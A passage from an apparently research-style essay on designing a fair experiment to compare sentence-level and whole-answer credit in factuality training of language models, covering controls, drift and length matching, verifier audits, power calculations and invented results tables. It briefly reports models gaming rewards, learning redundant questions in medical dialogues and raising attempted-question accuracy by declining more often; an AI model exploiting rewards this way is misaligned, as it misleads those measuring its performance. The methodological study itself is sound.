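For the smallest DeepSeek model, removing the penalty for redundant sentences lowered two averages over five test sets. The share of answers supported by the passage fell from 79.8 to 77.9 per cent, and the overlap with reference answers fell from 62.3 to 61.1. Overlap rose slightly on HotpotQA, one of the two training sources, from 67.0 to 67.4, but fell by an average of 1.5 points on the other four sets. The differences are small, but they fit the idea that padding does more harm on unfamiliar questions. Removing the penalty for repeated wording lowered average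 overlap more, by 7.6 points.

The *Baichuan-M3* project ran into the same problem in simulated medical consultations, where the model learned to ask redundant questions when it received one reward for the whole conversation. Penalizing the whole conversation reduced the repetition but made the questioning much less logical. The researchers then reduced the reward only for the exchange that contained the repetition, which also reduced repetition but kept the questioning coherent. For example, if a conversation scores 0.8 in a group with an average of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1, most of its exchanges have an advantage of 1. For an exchange with a repeated question, the score is multiplied by 0.1, which gives that exchange an advantage of −6.2.

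## How to run a fair comparison

No experiment so far has changed only the unit of credit, kept drift and answer length equal, and tested each kind of shift separately. A research group could do this with existing methods. The main difficulty would be making the experiment large enough to detect differences of a few points.

### One set of answers for every arm

Biographies make a good training domain because it is easy to change their subject, format, length or obscurity one at a time. The group takes one model, samples eight 200-word biographies of each of several thousand people, and has one verifier judge every claim. For each person it picks two biographies that differ in factual precision but hardly in length. The questions, answers and verdicts then stay fixed, and each arm of the experiment (each version of the training) uses them differently:

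| Arm | Winner of the pair | Sentences that get credit |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | Higher factual precision | All |
| Sentence credit | Higher factual precision | True ones in the winner, false ones in the loser |
| Random mask | Higher factual precision | As many as under sentence credit, picked at random |
| General preference | Whichever a judge of overall quality prefers | All |

The main comparison is between whole-answer and sentence credit, which differ only in the words the update applies to. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) similarly varied only the loss function, training 20 versions of DPO on mathematics problems five times each with the same data and code. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Li found that none beat plain DPO.

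The random mask is a control, because dropping sentences may by itself strengthen the training signal on the remaining ones. If the random mask did as well as sentence credit, the verdicts would not explain the benefit. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used a random reward as a similar control when they trained models to reason in Greek.

The general-preference arm uses the same pairs of biographies as the whole-answer arm and changes only the label. The group should report how often the two labels disagree. If they agree on 80 per cent of pairs, the two arms differ in only a fifth of their training data.

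Testing an all-or-nothing reward requires online training. Offline, the all-or-nothing rule can rank a pair only if exactly one biography is free of errors, and factual precision picks the same winner in every such pair. Online, the group can run GRPO twice with the same claim verifier, rewarding the share of supported claims in one run and only flawless answers in the other. Both runs should treat "I don't know" the same way and use the same bonuses. In *Only Say What You Know*, the fractional reward also included terms for detail and relevance, so it differed from the all-or-nothing reward in more than the scoring rule.

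The group can also repeat the main comparison using online training, but with less control. The arms start with the same model, questions and verifier, but they train on different answers once their models diverge.

### Matching steps, drift and length

Every arm should get the same number of training steps and tuning runs. Equal steps don't guarantee equal drift from the starting model, though, and drift matters most for the out-of-domain tests. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained models on new tasks and measured how much their performance dropped on unrelated ones. Drift measured on the new task accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in that drop in a toy image experiment and 71 per cent in language models.

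*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) found that performance rises and then falls as drift grows, so a comparison of final checkpoints could catch one method near its peak and another past it. It is better to save checkpoints throughout training, measure their KL divergence on the same unused biographies, and compare the methods at several equal levels of drift. Researchers should choose settings using only in-domain validation questions, because choosing them on the shifted tests would make those tests part of the training.

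Matching drift is a practical precaution, but it guarantees little by itself. A theorem in *TMS* (2026) limits the change in a model's average score to the average of $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ over the test questions. Scores run from 0 to 1, so the limit allows any change in score once the KL divergence reaches 0.5. A 300-token answer exceeds that threshold with an average divergence of 0.002 per token.

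Changes in answer length can distort retained gain even if a model learns nothing about accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues asked for 100 words instead of 500, precision was 4 points higher on biographies but only 1.2 points higher on descriptions of other subjects (98.1 against 96.9 per cent). A method that only shortened answers by that much would therefore appear to have a retained gain of 0.3. The group should test each model both with and without a required word count. The test without one still matters because the model may have learned to leave out doubtful claims, which would be a real improvement.

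### One shift at a time

| Test | Request | Change from training |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 200-word biographies of equally famous people | New people only |
| Subject | 200-word descriptions of well-documented diseases | Subject |
| Format | 200-word comparisons of two famous people | Question format |
| Length | 500-word biographies of famous people | Length |
| Obscurity | 200-word biographies of little-known people | Obscurity |
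| Combined | Single-fact questions about diseases, some with a false premise | Subject, format and length |

Single-fact questions both change the format and shorten the answer, so they appear only in the combined test. A second experiment should train on diseases and test on people, because transfer may be easier in one direction than in the other.

A fair comparison also requires scoring the starting model on every test set, because how much harder one test set is than another depends on the model. Karouzos and colleagues used two starting models. One scored 29 points lower on news summaries than on Reddit summaries, and the other scored less than 3 points lower.

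### Checking the test scores

The verifier that scores the tests should use a different language model and different evidence from the verifier that labelled the training answers. It should score all the arms together, with their labels hidden, using saved search results. Amatya and colleagues found that regenerating one set of test questions changed the same model's absolute scores by about 19 points, so scores from separate evaluations are not comparable.

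Human annotators should then check a sample of claims from every test domain. Amatya and colleagues took 50 claims from each of six sets of answers, with at most one per answer, which prevents a few long biographies from dominating the sample. The annotators should be free to search for more evidence, or they will repeat the verifier's mistakes about facts that are hard to look up.

Suppose people check 100 accepted and 100 rejected claims in a domain and confirm 97 per cent of the acceptances and 65 per cent of the rejections, as in that audit. The margins of error are about 3 and 9 points. If the verifier accepts half of all claims, a corrected estimate of precision has a margin of about 5 points. A sample of this size is enough to detect a verifier that fails badly in one domain, but too small to establish a 3-point difference between arms.

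### What to report

For every arm, training run and test, the group should publish:

- correct and incorrect claims per answer, with and without irrelevant claims;
- answer length and drift from the starting model;
- the share of questions the model declined, its accuracy on those it attempted and its accuracy on all of them;
- absolute scores, including the starting model's;
- the difference between arms with its margin of error, and the retained gain alongside the two gains that produced it.

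A fair comparison needs to report accuracy both on all questions and on attempted questions. In Amatya and colleagues' common test, FLAME's accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions rose from 18.1 to 21.5 per cent only because the model declined to answer more often. Researchers should also publish results for each question so that others can run paired tests.

### How many questions

The number of questions needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting, $\delta$, and on $V$, the variance of the difference between two models' scores on one question:

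$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,V}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{7.85\,V}{\delta^2}$$

The figure 7.85 corresponds to a 5 per cent false-alarm risk and 80 per cent power, meaning that the test would detect a true difference of size $\delta$ four times in five. A yes-or-no question that a model gets right half the time has a variance of $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. If each arm answers its own set of questions, the variances add to give $V=0.5$. With 500 questions per arm, the smallest detectable difference is then about 9 points. Detecting a 3-point difference takes about 4,400 questions per arm.

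A gain is the difference between scores before and after training. To test whether it shrinks under shift, one subtracts the out-of-domain gain from the in-domain gain. The two gains come from different questions, so their variances add, and the result has twice the variance of one gain. Detecting a 3-point difference between gains therefore takes twice as many questions as detecting a 3-point gain, or about 8,700 in each of the four cells (before and after training, in and out of domain). Comparing two arms in one domain takes fewer questions because both start from the same score, which cancels out.

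Testing both models on the same questions reduces these numbers, because a paired comparison removes the variance caused by some questions being harder for both models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the paired variance is usually close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is a model's accuracy. At 50 per cent accuracy, pairing therefore halves $V$ from 0.5 to 0.25.

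Two versions of one model may agree even more often. In Amatya and colleagues' test, FactGRPO's reinforcement stage turned 38 of 817 TruthfulQA answers from wrong to right and 42 from right to wrong. This changed 9.8 per cent of the verdicts, which makes $V$ about 0.098. This is an optimistic case because the stage barely changed the model and accuracy was under 25 per cent.

| Design | $V$ | Detectable with 500 questions | Questions for 3 points | Questions per cell for a 3-point difference between gains |
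|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 0.50 | 8.9 points | 4,400 | 8,700 |
| Paired, Wang's rule | 0.25 | 6.3 points | 2,200 | 4,400 |
| Paired, few verdicts change | 0.098 | 3.9 points | 850 | 1,700 |

Evaluations of long answers need fewer questions because each answer receives a fractional score. Amatya and colleagues compared *FactAlign*'s released model with its starting model on the same 190 prompts, and the released model scored 2.7 points higher on F1@100 (95 per cent interval 1.3 to 4.2). With that much noise, 190 prompts are enough to detect a difference of about 2 points between two particular models.

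Sampling several answers to each question also helps, by averaging out the randomness in what a model writes. In an example from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, ten answers per question instead of one cut the smallest detectable difference by more than 40 per cent. (Another of Miller's examples arrives at 969 questions for a 3-point difference. The correlation of 0.5 that it assumes would halve the variance, where the paper cuts it by a third, so about 730 would do.)

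The number of questions needed goes back up when the questions are related. Four questions about one person are not independent tests, and neither are 25 claims from one biography. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage, which is like having a ninth as many questions. The software library *evalci* (2026) handles grouped questions and calculates power.

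Testing several shifts also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the 5 per cent risk is divided equally among the four single shifts, each needs 42 per cent more questions. The comparison may also need to detect differences smaller than 3 points. In Li's study, five training methods differed by up to 19.3 points on the kind of problem they had trained on, but by only about half a point on harder mathematics and on general tests.

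### Why one training run is not enough

None of these figures account for variation between training runs. Retraining the same arm with a different random seed, which changes details such as the order of the data, gives a different model. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times, and the resulting models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent. They had already built five new datasets to look for differences smaller than this spread, and concluded that they should have checked seeds first. They calculate that, with this much variation, detecting a 6.3-point difference at 90 per cent power takes about 11 runs per arm, and detecting a 3.2-point difference takes about 40.

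Results vary less between runs in other set-ups. The standard deviation between Li's DPO runs was 0.6 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.0 for one with 3 billion. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) gives a rule for comparing two single runs: a difference should count as real only if it exceeds 2.77 standard deviations. For Li's two models, that is 1.7 and 5.6 points. The group has to measure the variation for each set-up, and should also confirm that changing the seed changes the model, because a software fault in Li's first runs made different seeds produce identical results.

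Seeds can be paired, as questions can, by running each arm with the same seeds and subtracting scores within each pair. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a new training method beat GRPO by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points with three shared seeds. The standard deviation of those differences is 0.17, compared with 0.76 if the seeds were unrelated. Three pairs are too few to measure the benefit of pairing precisely, and it may be smaller when two methods respond differently to the same data order.

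With $S$ pairs of runs and $n$ questions, the variance of the measured difference is roughly

$$\frac{\tau^2}{S}+\frac{V}{n}$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true difference from one pair of runs to the next. Take the 2,200 paired questions that should detect 3 points, and suppose $\tau$ is 2 points. With one pair of runs, the smallest detectable difference is really about 6.3 points. Five pairs bring it down to 3.9, and slightly more after allowing for how poorly five values estimate $\tau$. Beyond a certain point, more runs help more than more questions. They need not be expensive with small models: Li's 240 or so runs took about 235 GPU-hours in total.

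A fair comparison also requires more than one model size. In Li's comparison, the method that came last at 1.5 billion parameters came first at 7 billion, although the larger models had no proper repeat runs.

### Reading the results

The invented results below show factual precision in per cent, and claims per answer on the out-of-domain test. Six rows show possible results for sentence credit, all with the same starting model and whole-answer arm for comparison. The group has decided in advance that a difference under 3 points is too small to matter.

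| Result | In-domain | Out-of-domain | Retained gain | Out-of-domain lead over whole-answer credit (95% interval) | Correct / incorrect claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60 | 50 | – | – | 10.0 / 10.0 |
| Whole-answer credit | 70 | 56 | 0.60 | – | 9.8 / 7.7 |
| Sentence credit: better | 73 | 61 | 0.85 | +5.0 (3.2 to 6.8) | 10.0 / 6.4 |
| Sentence credit: stronger everywhere | 76 | 59 | 0.56 | +3.0 (1.2 to 4.8) | 9.9 / 6.9 |
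| Sentence credit: too specialized | 74 | 53 | 0.21 | −3.0 (−4.8 to −1.2) | 9.9 / 8.8 |
| Sentence credit: equivalent | 70.5 | 56.4 | 0.61 | +0.4 (−1.4 to 2.2) | 9.7 / 7.5 |
| Sentence credit: unclear | 71 | 57.5 | 0.68 | +1.5 (−3.0 to 6.0) | 9.6 / 7.1 |
| Sentence credit: shorter | 73 | 61 | 0.85 | +5.0 (3.2 to 6.8) | 4.7 / 3.0 |

The "better" result supports fact-level credit, provided the random mask does not perform as well. The "stronger everywhere" result also supports it for someone choosing a model to release, although a slightly smaller share of the in-domain gain transfers to other domains. In the "too specialized" result, sentence credit performs better in-domain but worse elsewhere, so whole-answer credit is the better choice for unfamiliar questions.

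Neither an "equivalent" nor an "unclear" result shows a significant difference, but only an "equivalent" result is evidence that the unit of credit hardly matters, because its whole interval lies within 3 points of zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets such limits in advance and adds two checks. The first compares a model with itself, which should show no difference. The second uses a change with a known effect to show that the test can detect a real difference. For the second check, the group could give the starting model reference documents and confirm that its precision rises.

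The "shorter" result has the same precision as the "better" one but less than half as many correct claims. A lead in precision therefore supports sentence-level credit only if it remains when both models have to write 200 words.

The answer to the main question should be based on the lead over whole-answer credit, because retained gain is much noisier. If each gain has a standard error of 1 point, the 95 per cent intervals for retained gains of 0.60 and 0.85 overlap, even though the 5-point lead is clear.

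The general-preference arm is used to test whether the basis of the reward matters, separately from the unit of credit. If this arm reached only 51 per cent out of domain while whole-answer and sentence credit both reached 56, only the basis would matter. An average over the shifts can also hide opposite effects. Sentence credit might lead by 6 points on diseases and trail by 6 on comparisons of two people, in which case a developer would have to choose according to the questions users ask.
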